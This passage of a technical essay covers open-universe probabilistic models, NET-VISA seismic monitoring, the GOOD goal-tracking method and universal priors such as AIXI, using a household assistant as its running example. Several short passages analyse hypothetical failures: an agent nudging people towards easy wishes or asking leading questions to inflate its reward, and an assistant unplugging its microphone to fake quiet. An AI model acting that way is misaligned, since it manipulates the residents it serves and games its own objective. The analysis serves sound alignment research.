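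Identity uncertainty, or not knowing whether two observations refer to the same object, causes errors. In 2002, the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and Peter Norvig, because citations come in many formats and contain mistakes. Russell reports that an open-universe model, which inferred which citations referred to the same paper, made between a third and a half as many errors as CiteSeer on four collections of citations. It also read each citation more accurately when a paper had many of them, since they all had to agree on the title and authors. An assistant could similarly interpret three vague requests more accurately by inferring that they express the same wish.

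*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language of the same name, short for Bayesian logic, for writing such models. A BLOG model describes how to generate a world at random. It declares types of object, such as aircraft, and can specify objects that exist in every world. A number statement adds a random number of objects of some type, and a dependency statement gives the probabilities for their attributes and relations. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) extends the language by drawing the unknown objects from Dirichlet processes, so a designer can combine the two tools.

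Objects can also generate other objects. In a radar example from Milch's *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (2007), each aircraft may produce a blip at each time step, and a separate statement adds false alarms that no aircraft produced. An origin function records an object's source, such as a blip's aircraft and time. Because of these records, only one sequence of random choices can produce a given world, so the world's probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The number of possible worlds grows quickly. Russell's model of burglar alarms, with up to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each, has 317,680,374.

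### From balls in an urn to requests in a household

Milch's simplest example is an urn with an unknown number of balls. The number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Someone twice draws a ball at random, records its colour and puts it back. Each record has a 20% chance of being wrong. If both draws are recorded as blue, was the same ball drawn twice?

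With $n$ balls in the urn, the chance of drawing the same one twice is $1/n$. The average of this over the prior, leaving out the empty urn, is 0.208. Two blue notes have probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34 if they describe the same ball, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they describe different balls. So

$$P(\text{same ball} \mid \text{blue, blue}) = \frac{0.208 \times 0.34}{0.208 \times 0.34 + 0.792 \times 0.25} \approx 0.26$$

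If one note reads "blue" and the other "green", the probability falls to 0.14 rather than zero, because one of the notes may be wrong. The notes are also evidence of how many balls the urn holds. Ten blue notes in a row raise the probability of there being only one ball from 1.5% to about 9%, and lower the expected number from 6.0 to 4.5.

A household's goals can take the place of the balls, and residents' requests the place of the draws. Instead of a colour, each goal has an area of household life, such as lighting or meals. In a simplified notation based on BLOG, the model is:

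```
#Goal ~ Poisson(6)
Area(g) ~ Uniform(ten areas)
GoalBehind(r) ~ Uniform(goals that exist)
Text(r) ~ Wording(Area(GoalBehind(r)))
```

The two residents' earlier requests, about the hall light and the dark stairs, both concern lighting. For simplicity, we assume that the wording of a request always reveals its area. If a single goal explains both requests, the chance that both concern lighting is 1/10. If there are two goals, it is 1/100. The prior probability of a shared goal is still 0.208, so the posterior is 0.72. This is much higher than for the balls because goals are easier to distinguish by ten areas than balls are by two colours, especially when the wording is never misleading.

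The model also implies a 94% probability that the household has at least one goal that neither request was about. This probability was 96% before the assistant read the requests, so it comes almost entirely from the designer's assumption that households have six goals on average. Any such goal must concern one of the ten areas.

So far the goals have no owners. The designer could add owners by generating goals separately for each resident, with an origin function that records whose goal each one is. If residents voice only their own goals, two requests from different people can't share a goal, so the probability of 0.72 drops to zero. If the designer also allows goals that belong to the whole household, the probability becomes positive again.

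When two people both want nobody to fall on the stairs, they might share one goal or have two goals with the same content. The urn example doesn't raise this question, because either the same ball was drawn twice or it wasn't. For goals, the designer answers it by writing the number statement, before any evidence comes in. One reasonable policy is to count two wishes as one goal if whatever satisfies one always satisfies the other, but BLOG doesn't supply this or any other policy.

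### When a model defines exactly one distribution

A set of probability statements can easily fit many distributions or none. Suppose Ana wants dinner at whatever time Ben wants it, and Ben wants it at whatever time Ana does. Both statements hold if the two want to eat at seven or if they want to eat at eight, so the statements fit any split of probability between those times. Milch and colleagues showed that a BLOG model specifies a unique distribution if it satisfies certain acyclicity conditions. These rule out loops like Ana and Ben's, and chains of dependence that go back forever.

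The conditions can hold even when a diagram of every possible dependence contains a loop. In another of Milch's examples, a hurricane will hit two cities in an unknown order, and the second city prepares according to the damage in the first. The diagram has a loop because each city's preparations might depend on damage in the other, but in any particular world one city is hit first and the dependence runs in one direction. A household model could likewise let whoever gets home first influence what the other person wants for dinner.

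No algorithm can decide for every model whether it is well-formed, but Russell notes that a program can easily check some sufficient conditions. Milch's proofs covered only discrete variables, so they would not apply to a goal whose importance is a continuous weight. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018) extends the uniqueness result to models that mix discrete and continuous variables.

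### Computing with partial worlds

A possible world can be infinitely large. For example, an aircraft has a position at every future time step, and no computer could fill in all of them. BLOG's inference algorithm therefore works with partial worlds, which give values only to the evidence, the variables in the question, and whatever those depend on. Each partial world stands for all the complete worlds that agree with it. To infer whether two requests share a goal, the assistant doesn't need to assign an area to goals nobody has mentioned.

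Like Choi and Kim's sampler, the algorithm explores the possibilities through random changes, which can add a goal, remove one, or move a request from one goal to another. For any well-formed model, the results converge to the exact posterior if these changes can eventually lead from any relevant partial world to any other.

An algorithm that converges in the long run may still be too slow to be useful. Russell wrote in 2015 that general-purpose inference was too slow and that most real applications needed specially designed samplers. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, proved that a sampler for partial worlds was correct and showed that it ran much faster than earlier ones on several test cases. A compiler for BLOG later made inference more than a hundred times faster in some experiments. Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time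 Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, found a restricted class of problems solvable in polynomial time even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite. Their method bounds a probability as tightly as proofs of limited complexity allow, but does not compute the posterior itself.

A reply to Russell in *Communications of the ACM* objected that researchers had already developed many efficient algorithms for combining logic with probability, and cited Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical statements. These networks are a poor fit for an unknown number of objectives, because weights learned with one number of objects don't carry over to another. Russell points out that adding irrelevant objects can change such a model's predictions by any amount.

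### Earthquakes as unknown objects

The best evidence that open-universe models work on a large scale comes from monitoring for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from a worldwide network of sensors, and its software must determine which detections came from the same earthquake or explosion. About 90% of the detections are false alarms. NET-VISA, a system that Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth designed for this task, treats seismic events as the unknown objects. It infers how many events occurred, each event's time, location, depth and magnitude, and which detections each event caused.

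The model has much the same structure as the radar example. A number statement generates events, and each event produces at most one detection of each type of seismic wave at each station. The probability of a detection depends on the event's magnitude, its depth and its distance from the station. Further statements generate the false alarms. NET-VISA uses its own algorithm instead of BLOG's general-purpose sampler. The algorithm proposes events that could explain the detections, reassigns detections among them, adjusts each event's time and place, and deletes events that explain too little.

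The CTBTO's existing software produces an automatic bulletin of events, which human analysts then correct. Russell reports that in 2009 the automatic bulletin missed 27.4% of 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, whereas NET-VISA missed 11.1%. A later comparison covered thirteen months of routine operation, from July 2018 to July 2019:

| | Existing software | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events in the analysts' bulletin that it found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
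| Share of its own events that were not in the analysts' bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

The second row overstates the number of false events because the analysts' bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded. The bulletin is also an imperfect standard because analysts build it by correcting the existing software's list, and NET-VISA learns many of its probabilities from the analysts' past decisions.

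Seismologists have records that don't depend on that bulletin. For 2013, these include a set of events located to within five kilometres, and NET-VISA found more of them than either the existing software or the analysts did. Comparisons with dense regional networks showed that it found up to 50% more real events than the analysts' final bulletins listed. NET-VISA's location estimate for North Korea's February 2013 nuclear test was 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance.

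That test is also relevant to unforeseen objectives. NET-VISA learns where earthquakes tend to happen, but a country could test a weapon somewhere that never has earthquakes, so the model reserves some probability for an event anywhere on Earth. The location term lowered the North Korean test's score by 12.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the most typical location that year. The total was still 821.5 because the detections provided such strong evidence.

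Reserving probability for the unexpected worked here because the designers knew what an unexpected event could be. Every explosion has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude. From these, physics predicts roughly when the waves will reach each station and how strong they will be, so the software can recognise an explosion in a place that has never had one. An assistant has no comparable description of everything a resident might want, and no theory that predicts how someone with an unfamiliar wish will behave.

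Despite these advantages, adoption was slow. The project began in 2009, and since January 2018 analysts have used NET-VISA to look for events that the existing software missed. In 2023, the CTBTO was still testing it in a configuration that represented the full operational system (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, 2023). A working group of member states approved NET-VISA in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts' work, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives no date for the switch.

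The approved version of NET-VISA uses "long-term priors" instead of probabilities relearned every week from the previous sixty days. Shashkin's *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* reports that this change raised the share of reference events found from 77.0% to 78.0% and lowered a combined error measure from 0.233 to 0.228. The measure weights a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one. The CTBTO can choose this weighting because it knows the consequences of each kind of mistake.

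### From unknown items to unknown goals

NET-VISA only reports what happened, but an agent that acts must also plan without knowing which objects exist. The usual framework for acting with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over the state of the world and uses it to choose actions. Srivastava, Russell and others developed an open-universe version in 2013. Braun and Möller (2020) note in *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* that this version generates strategies by sampling.

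*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies the open-universe idea to objectives. Its example is an agent that buys ingredients for a cake. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent knows which products might be on sale but not which are in stock. In an open-universe POMDP, it doesn't know what products the shop sells or how many there are. In both cases it knows exactly what the customer wants. In an assistance game, the agent doesn't know the customer's goal, but there is only one goal, it never changes, and it comes from a set that the designer specified.

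Their Open-Universe Assistance Game replaces the single preference parameter θ with a set of goals that can change at every step:

$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; \{\theta_t^1, \theta_t^2, \dots\}$$

The customer might first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve people, then mention that it can't contain dairy. The game's state includes all the current goals, and the rule for how states change covers how goals appear and disappear. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. When the agent puts the right items in the cart, it removes the corresponding goals from the set.

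This allows for preferences that people work out as they go along, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game does not. But when the reward counts goals, it matters more whether two descriptions refer to the same goal. If "no dairy" and "suitable for my lactose-intolerant aunt" are two goals, avoiding milk earns twice as much as it would if they were one. Satisfying a preference for a brand of vanilla also earns as much as avoiding an allergen. Standing constraints need special treatment too, because an empty cart already contains no dairy, and an agent that crossed off the goal at that point might buy butter later.

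If the agent's questions can influence which goals the customer adopts, an agent that maximised this reward would benefit from encouraging many small wishes that are easy to satisfy. For example, it could earn three more rewards by offering a choice of candles, napkins and sprinkles, without making the cake any better. A designer could weight goals differently or penalise this kind of influence, but would then have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

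### How GOOD tracks goals

Ma and colleagues say that exact inference in their game is intractable. They approximate it with a method called GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), which uses language models to maintain a list of candidate goal sets. After each round of conversation it does three things:

1. It proposes new goal sets, based on the current ones and on what the person has just said. These can include goals that the person only implied.
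2. It removes goal sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant, for instance because the agent has already achieved them.
3. It ranks the rest and passes the result to another language model, which chooses an action or asks another question.

One version of GOOD asks a language model which set is most likely. The other compares sets in pairs. The model uses the conversation to pick the more likely of two sets, and the winner gets two wins while the loser gets two losses. If both sets seem equally plausible, each gets one win, and if both seem equally implausible, each gets one loss. A Beta distribution then describes each set's underlying win rate. By default, the agent treats a set as reliable if the distribution's mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02.

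A set that has won three comparisons and lost none meets this standard. Its Beta distribution has parameters 7 and 1, since each starts at one, which gives a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. After two wins the mean is only 0.83. The mean estimates how often the set would beat other candidates on the list, not the probability that it describes what the person wants. A mediocre candidate can have a high win rate against worse ones. The rule for equally implausible sets offers some protection. If the language model identifies every candidate as poor, none will reach the threshold and the agent can keep asking questions.

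An earlier version, which Ma described in a master's thesis, was closer to ordinary Bayesian inference. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates a person with a given goal, and the probability it assigns to the person's actual words is the likelihood. The list of candidate goals also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the agent is considering cocoa and noodles and the person asks for something refreshing, the unspecified goal explains the request best, so the system proposes new goals. This is a little like the new table in the Chinese restaurant process, except that the new goals come from a language model instead of a base measure.

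### Tests in shopping, robotics and coding

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks in a robot simulator, and programming. Language models simulated the customers, following written profiles. One customer is a marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake, and another chooses food according to tarot readings. The programming tests included new Python functions and five bugs from real software projects. The researchers compared GOOD with two simpler baseline agents, one that had the full conversation but no list of goals and one that had only a summary of the conversation.

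In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This is modest support for tracking goals explicitly, since there were seven configurations and the best one could vary by domain. The advantage was larger in the robot and coding tests than in shopping, where many different carts would suit the same customer. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals, so the baselines were unlikely to score well, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is by design.

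Language models also did most of the scoring. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods in much the same order as the model did, with correlations of 0.99 on part of the shopping test and 0.85 on part of the robot test. This agreement supports using the model as a judge, but the raters were still assessing conversations with simulated customers. Each customer also had a fixed profile from the start, so the experiments mostly tested whether GOOD could uncover preferences written in advance. They provide less evidence about preferences that people form during a conversation, which were the reason for extending the assistance game.

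A separate test shows more clearly where GOOD's difficulty lies. Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and had a language model write four rephrasings of every option. This gave 20 candidate "goals" for each question, four of them correct. They then repeated the test without the options, so that a model had to generate ten candidates from the question alone:

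| Method | Correct answer among the candidates | Candidates generated from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33.3% |
| Asking a model for the most likely candidate | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| Asking a model for probabilities | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |
| Answering from the full question, with no candidates | – | 36.7% |

Pairwise comparison never failed when the correct answer was among the candidates, but it lost its whole advantage when the correct answer wasn't guaranteed to be there. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the ten generated candidates included the correct answer. If the ranking was as accurate as in the first test, the candidates included it only about a third of the time. Thirty quiz questions are a small sample and a loose stand-in for human wishes. Still, the result suggests that better ranking will do little for an agent whose main problem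 is that its candidate objectives don't include the right one.

### Which guarantees carry over to goals

A well-formed BLOG model is guaranteed to define exactly one distribution, and BLOG's sampler is guaranteed to converge on the correct posterior. GOOD has neither guarantee, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is optimal or that it converges. GOOD has no explicit prior over sets of goals, and its pairwise judgements might not fit any distribution, since a language model could rate set A above set B, B above C, and C above A. Running more comparisons would estimate the win rates more precisely, but wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

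NET-VISA also gave up the general-purpose sampler, but it kept an explicit probability model. It can calculate which of any two explanations of the same signals is more probable, and seismologists can compare its choice with an independent record. GOOD takes its form of representation from the open-universe approach, a list of goals that can grow and shrink. Because the goals are in plain language, a customer who saw "birthday cake with walnuts" at the top of the list could correct it before the agent bought anything.

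A designer could instead write a proper BLOG model of a household's goals and keep both guarantees. The sampler would then converge to the posterior for that model, even if the model was wrong about the household. For example, if the ten areas of household life don't include noise, no possible world contains a wish for quiet, no matter how many goals the number statement allows.

BLOG can avoid a fixed list of areas. Text strings are one of its built-in types, so a goal's main attribute could be a description of any length. A prior that gave some probability to every string would cover every goal that anyone could put into words, including "don't wake the baby". But the model would also need a dependency statement for how a person with that goal behaves, and this requires some way to interpret the string. GOOD uses a language model for the interpretation. The alternative is to describe each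 objective with a computer program, which a machine can run without interpreting natural language.

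## Universal priors over every computable objective

The Dirichlet process and the BLOG model both missed the resident's wish for quiet because their designers had left out noise. In the third view, designers don't have to list features or areas. The agent starts with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. If the assistant has a microphone, some program calculates how loud the house is from the recordings, and another counts the cat's meals since midnight.

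The case for this view is that an agent that doesn't know what people want should rule out as little as possible, since no evidence can raise an objective's probability from zero. The hypothesis space includes every computable objective, even those that never occurred to the designers. The preference for short programs lets the agent learn from a few evenings, because it gives complicated explanations little weight until the evidence supports them. There is also a theorem that bounds how much a poor prior can harm predictions.

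### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in 1964 as a way to predict sequences. It needs a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program in some language. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of a source $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates sequences as $\nu$ does. Each source gets a weight of about 2 to the power of minus this length, so ten extra bits make a source about a thousand times less probable. The weights add up to at most one, provided that no program is the beginning of another. To predict, the agent averages over all the sources:

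$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a sequence from source $\nu$ begins with $x$. One term belongs to the true source $\mu$, and no term is negative, so $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every $x$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance and uses it to prove that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

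Dominance means that the logarithm of $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ can't exceed about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long the sequence is. The average of this logarithm over sequences from the true source is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the sum of the divergences at each step. The squared error of a prediction is never larger than the divergence at that step. So, up to a constant that depends on the machine,

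$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\Big[\sum_{a} \big(\mu(a \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side adds up the expected errors over an unlimited future, and the right side is a fixed number. For a deterministic source, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a similar bound on the total probability that the mixture assigns to wrong predictions. If a 100-bit program generates the household's washing-up rota, that total is at most about 69 over all future evenings.

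Unlike the assistant with two objectives on its list, the universal mixture would eventually predict that the resident washes up on 70% of evenings, because some short program produces that rate.

### From predictions to objectives

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are programs that turn actions into observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by the universal prior and chooses the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the prior covers every computable reward function as well as every computable environment. But AIXI still plans to maximise the reward signal it receives, whether or not that signal reflects what anyone wants.

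Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the signal with uncertainty about a utility function. Dewey's value learner predicts complete histories $h'$ that might follow from an action $a$ after the history so far, $h$. It then averages over the utility functions $U$ that might be the right one for judging each history:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

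The formula works with any set of utility functions, so a designer can include every computable one and weight each by the length of its program. The universal prior doesn't include $P(U \mid h')$, the rule for how events count as evidence about utility functions, so the designer also has to supply that. *Agents and Devices* (2018) shows how to build such a rule by extending Bayesian IRL to agents whose utility depends on the whole history. In one of its models, the person takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

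The choice of rule matters because the formula evaluates each future using the utility functions that the evidence in that future would favour. If the assistant can ask "You do like a clean floor, don't you?" and its rule takes a yes at face value, it can expect to shift probability towards an objective that is easy to satisfy, which gives it an incentive to ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents have this incentive and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. A consistent Bayesian model also removes the incentive if the assistant's actions can't change what residents want. The model would predict a yes to a leading question whatever the resident wanted, so the answer would be little evidence of their preferences.

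### Histories that stop

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, which is only one kind of utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to any continuous utility function of the history. Continuity roughly means that a long enough history determines the utility to any desired precision. A utility function that requires nobody ever to wake the baby is not continuous if the distant future counts as much as tonight. Without continuity, there may be no best plan. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is always slightly larger if it waits another step.

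Dewey's inner sum is a function of the history, so if it is continuous, this version of AIXI could use it as a utility function.

The extension has to handle hypotheses that stop making predictions. For example, a program might print a hundred observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs beforehand, so the prior has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance of what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and plans for the worst one.

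The interpretation of the missing probability can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If an ended history gives no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if the missing probability means ignorance, the worst future still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so an agent that plans for the worst future takes the risk.

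The two interpretations agree when zero is the lowest possible reward. When they differ, neither has a decisive argument in its favour. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong reason to think that the missing probability matches the chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Under the first interpretation, the designer must also assign a utility to histories that end, and the residents' behaviour in the kitchen is poor evidence of what that utility should be.

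### Perfect predictions and the wrong objective

Solomonoff's bound limits errors in predicting observations. Because the assistant never observes a utility function, the bound doesn't guarantee that the assistant's beliefs about utility functions will converge on the right one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* emphasizes that good prediction doesn't require identifying the true source. That helps in weather forecasting, but it is a weakness when an assistant has to act on what it thinks the source wants.

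Suppose only two utility functions remain plausible, the wish for quiet and the mix of tidiness and dinner that predicts the same behaviour. If the shortest program for the mix is 40 bits long and the shortest for quiet is 43, the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the mix. Everything the resident does in the evening has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the odds are still 8 to 1 after a thousand evenings. The assistant's predictions are perfect from the start, and Solomonoff's bound holds easily.

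Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 under the first utility function and waking the baby is worth −5 under the second. The expected value of vacuuming is 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 5, or about 0.33, so the assistant vacuums.

A defender of the universal prior can reply that real evidence is much richer than a record of who washed up. A resident who wants quiet also closes doors gently and whispers on the phone, and the prior already contains programs that connect these behaviours. The designers could also ask residents to rate each evening. The ratings would be observations, so the bound would cover predictions of them. Such evidence would distinguish the two utility functions in the kitchen, but no behaviour can distinguish some other reward functions. To infer an objective from ratings, the designers would also have to supply a theory of why people give them.

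### The choice of machine

The lengths of 40 and 43 bits depend on the universal machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for measuring sound, they might be swapped. The odds would then be 8 to 1 in favour of quiet, and the assistant would leave the vacuum cleaner in the cupboard. The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run, because switching machines changes every complexity, and therefore the bound on total error, by at most a constant. But when objectives predict the same behaviour, that constant can permanently determine what the assistant does.

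Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has a similar problem even though it observes its rewards. For an arbitrary computable policy, they built a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. Half of the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The ordinary mixture itself gets a much smaller weight, which still gives every computable environment positive probability, so the prior remains universal.

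If the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, the agent is 99% sure that deviating would be punished. It can't discover its mistake by following the policy, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, it expects deviating to earn less than 0.01, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. For example, AIXI could be stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when guessing at random would get half right.

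Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes an agent with a limited lifetime indifferent between all its actions. The universal machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them, so nothing the agent does affects what it expects to see. The machine is easy to dismiss as unnatural because it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime.

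Ruling out the machines that produce dogmatic priors is harder. One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions. But the dogmatic machine in the example needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the reverse translation is also short if the dogmatic policy is as simple as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter add that this proposal only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine. An earlier attempt to define a natural machine looked for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

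A better reply is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero whichever machine its designers choose. However, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the kitchen example, it would learn about the baby by vacuuming outside the bedroom door.

### What no computer can calculate

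Programs that stop printing also make the universal prior incomputable. Calculating the mixture exactly would require determining which programs will eventually print something. Running more programs for longer raises the estimates towards the true values, but there is no way to calculate how close they are. AIXI is also incomputable.

So any real system has to approximate, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what this costs. Let $\eta$ be the divergence between the ideal mixture and the approximate predictor, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. For a particular source, the total squared error is then at most of order

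$$K(\mu) + \eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$$

For a 30-bit source and an $\eta$ of 0.001, the second term is about a million. Li and Teng proved that the bound is tight for infinitely many sources. Their proof uses a predictor that matches the ideal mixture except after one rare sequence of observations, when it guesses at random for a long time. The mixture seldom generates that sequence, so the guessing adds little to the average. But if a source always begins with that sequence, the predictor always makes those random guesses.

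A wish that nobody foresaw may well be a rare case. The prior guarantees it some probability, but an approximation that is excellent on average could still handle it badly.

The best reply is that average error matters too, and when Li and Teng average over sources according to the prior, approximation adds an error of only order $\eta$. They also show that designers can protect rare cases by giving them more weight in training. This is practical to some degree, since researchers have already trained neural networks on the output of random programs with limits on length and running time. But designers can only give extra weight to kinds of wishes that they know are rare, and the universal prior was meant to cover the kinds they don't know about.

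### Utilities without a limit

The universal prior also causes problems when utility has no upper limit. For example, a resident's utility might be the number of guests who get a good meal. A short program can describe a world in which baking tonight somehow leads to a feast for $10^{10^{100}}$ people. The world's prior probability falls only with the length of the program, so a 200-bit program has a weight of about $10^{-60}$, and multiplying the number of guests by this weight still leaves an enormous expected utility.

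De Blanc (2007) proved a formal version of this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. As $n$ increases, the largest output of any of the first $n$ programs on a list exceeds any given computable function of $n$ infinitely often, while the probabilities stay above a computable lower bound. So infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. A computable utility function therefore has a well-defined expected value for every action only if it is bounded.

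De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly. If utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the assistant has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest solution. The value learner requires a slightly stronger condition, a common bound, because it averages over infinitely many utility functions. Even if each function is bounded, the average can diverge if the bounds grow fast enough. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) puts all the functions on a scale from 0 to 1. This prevents divergence, but the designers must decide how to fit every possible wish onto the scale. If they stretch each utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, a mild preference about napkins counts as much as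 a desperate wish for sleep.

Another way to keep de Blanc's theorem from applying directly is to define utility on something other than the agent's perceptions. This also addresses a separate problem. If the assistant's utility depends on its sound recordings, it can satisfy the wish for quiet by unplugging the microphone. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's inferred model of the world instead. Utility then depends on the baby's sleep, and the recordings are only evidence about it.

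### An agent outside its own hypothesis space

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If two AIXI assistants share a kitchen, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment correctly, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply.

An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions with the same prior that it uses for observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that, for some sequences of actions, such an agent never reliably learns that its environment just repeats each action back to it. Their proof uses the worst possible sequence, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose it. They also show that rescaling the prior's probabilities to add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

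Game theorists met the underlying difficulty in the 1990s. Players who reason about each other need a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set with this property is the grain-of-truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed date, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever, the best response is always in the set too. Adding "copy the other player's last move" breaks this, because the best response may then be outside the set.

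Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability. Programs can use the oracle themselves, so a program could check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering this query at random. The program then outputs each number half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

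Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to define a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and completed the solution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of oracle for agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself.

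This is a good answer to the problem of an agent missing from its own hypothesis space, but it has limits. Wyeth and Hutter regard the need for unlimited computation as the main one. Having the truth in the hypothesis space also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent may avoid an action forever because the action might do permanent damage, and so never learn that it is safe. Agents do better with Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were true. They converge on strategies that are close to best responses to one another, but they can do this without learning what anyone wants.

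The set of all computable utility functions also leaves out people who don't have a utility function, which was the objection in *The Specification Trap*. Suppose a resident chooses quiet over a clean floor when someone mentions the baby, and a clean floor over quiet when someone mentions the guests. A short program can predict both choices, so the universal prior covers the resident's behaviour. But the program contains no ranking of quiet and clean floors for the assistant to maximise.

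## Expecting the hypothesis space to be incomplete

After fifty evenings in the kitchen, the assistant's odds that the resident cared about tidiness rather than dinner had passed a million to one. Yet under the assistant's model, a resident who cared about tidiness would have about one chance in 2,000 of cooking as often as this resident did. Both figures come from the same likelihoods, but the assistant calculated only the odds.

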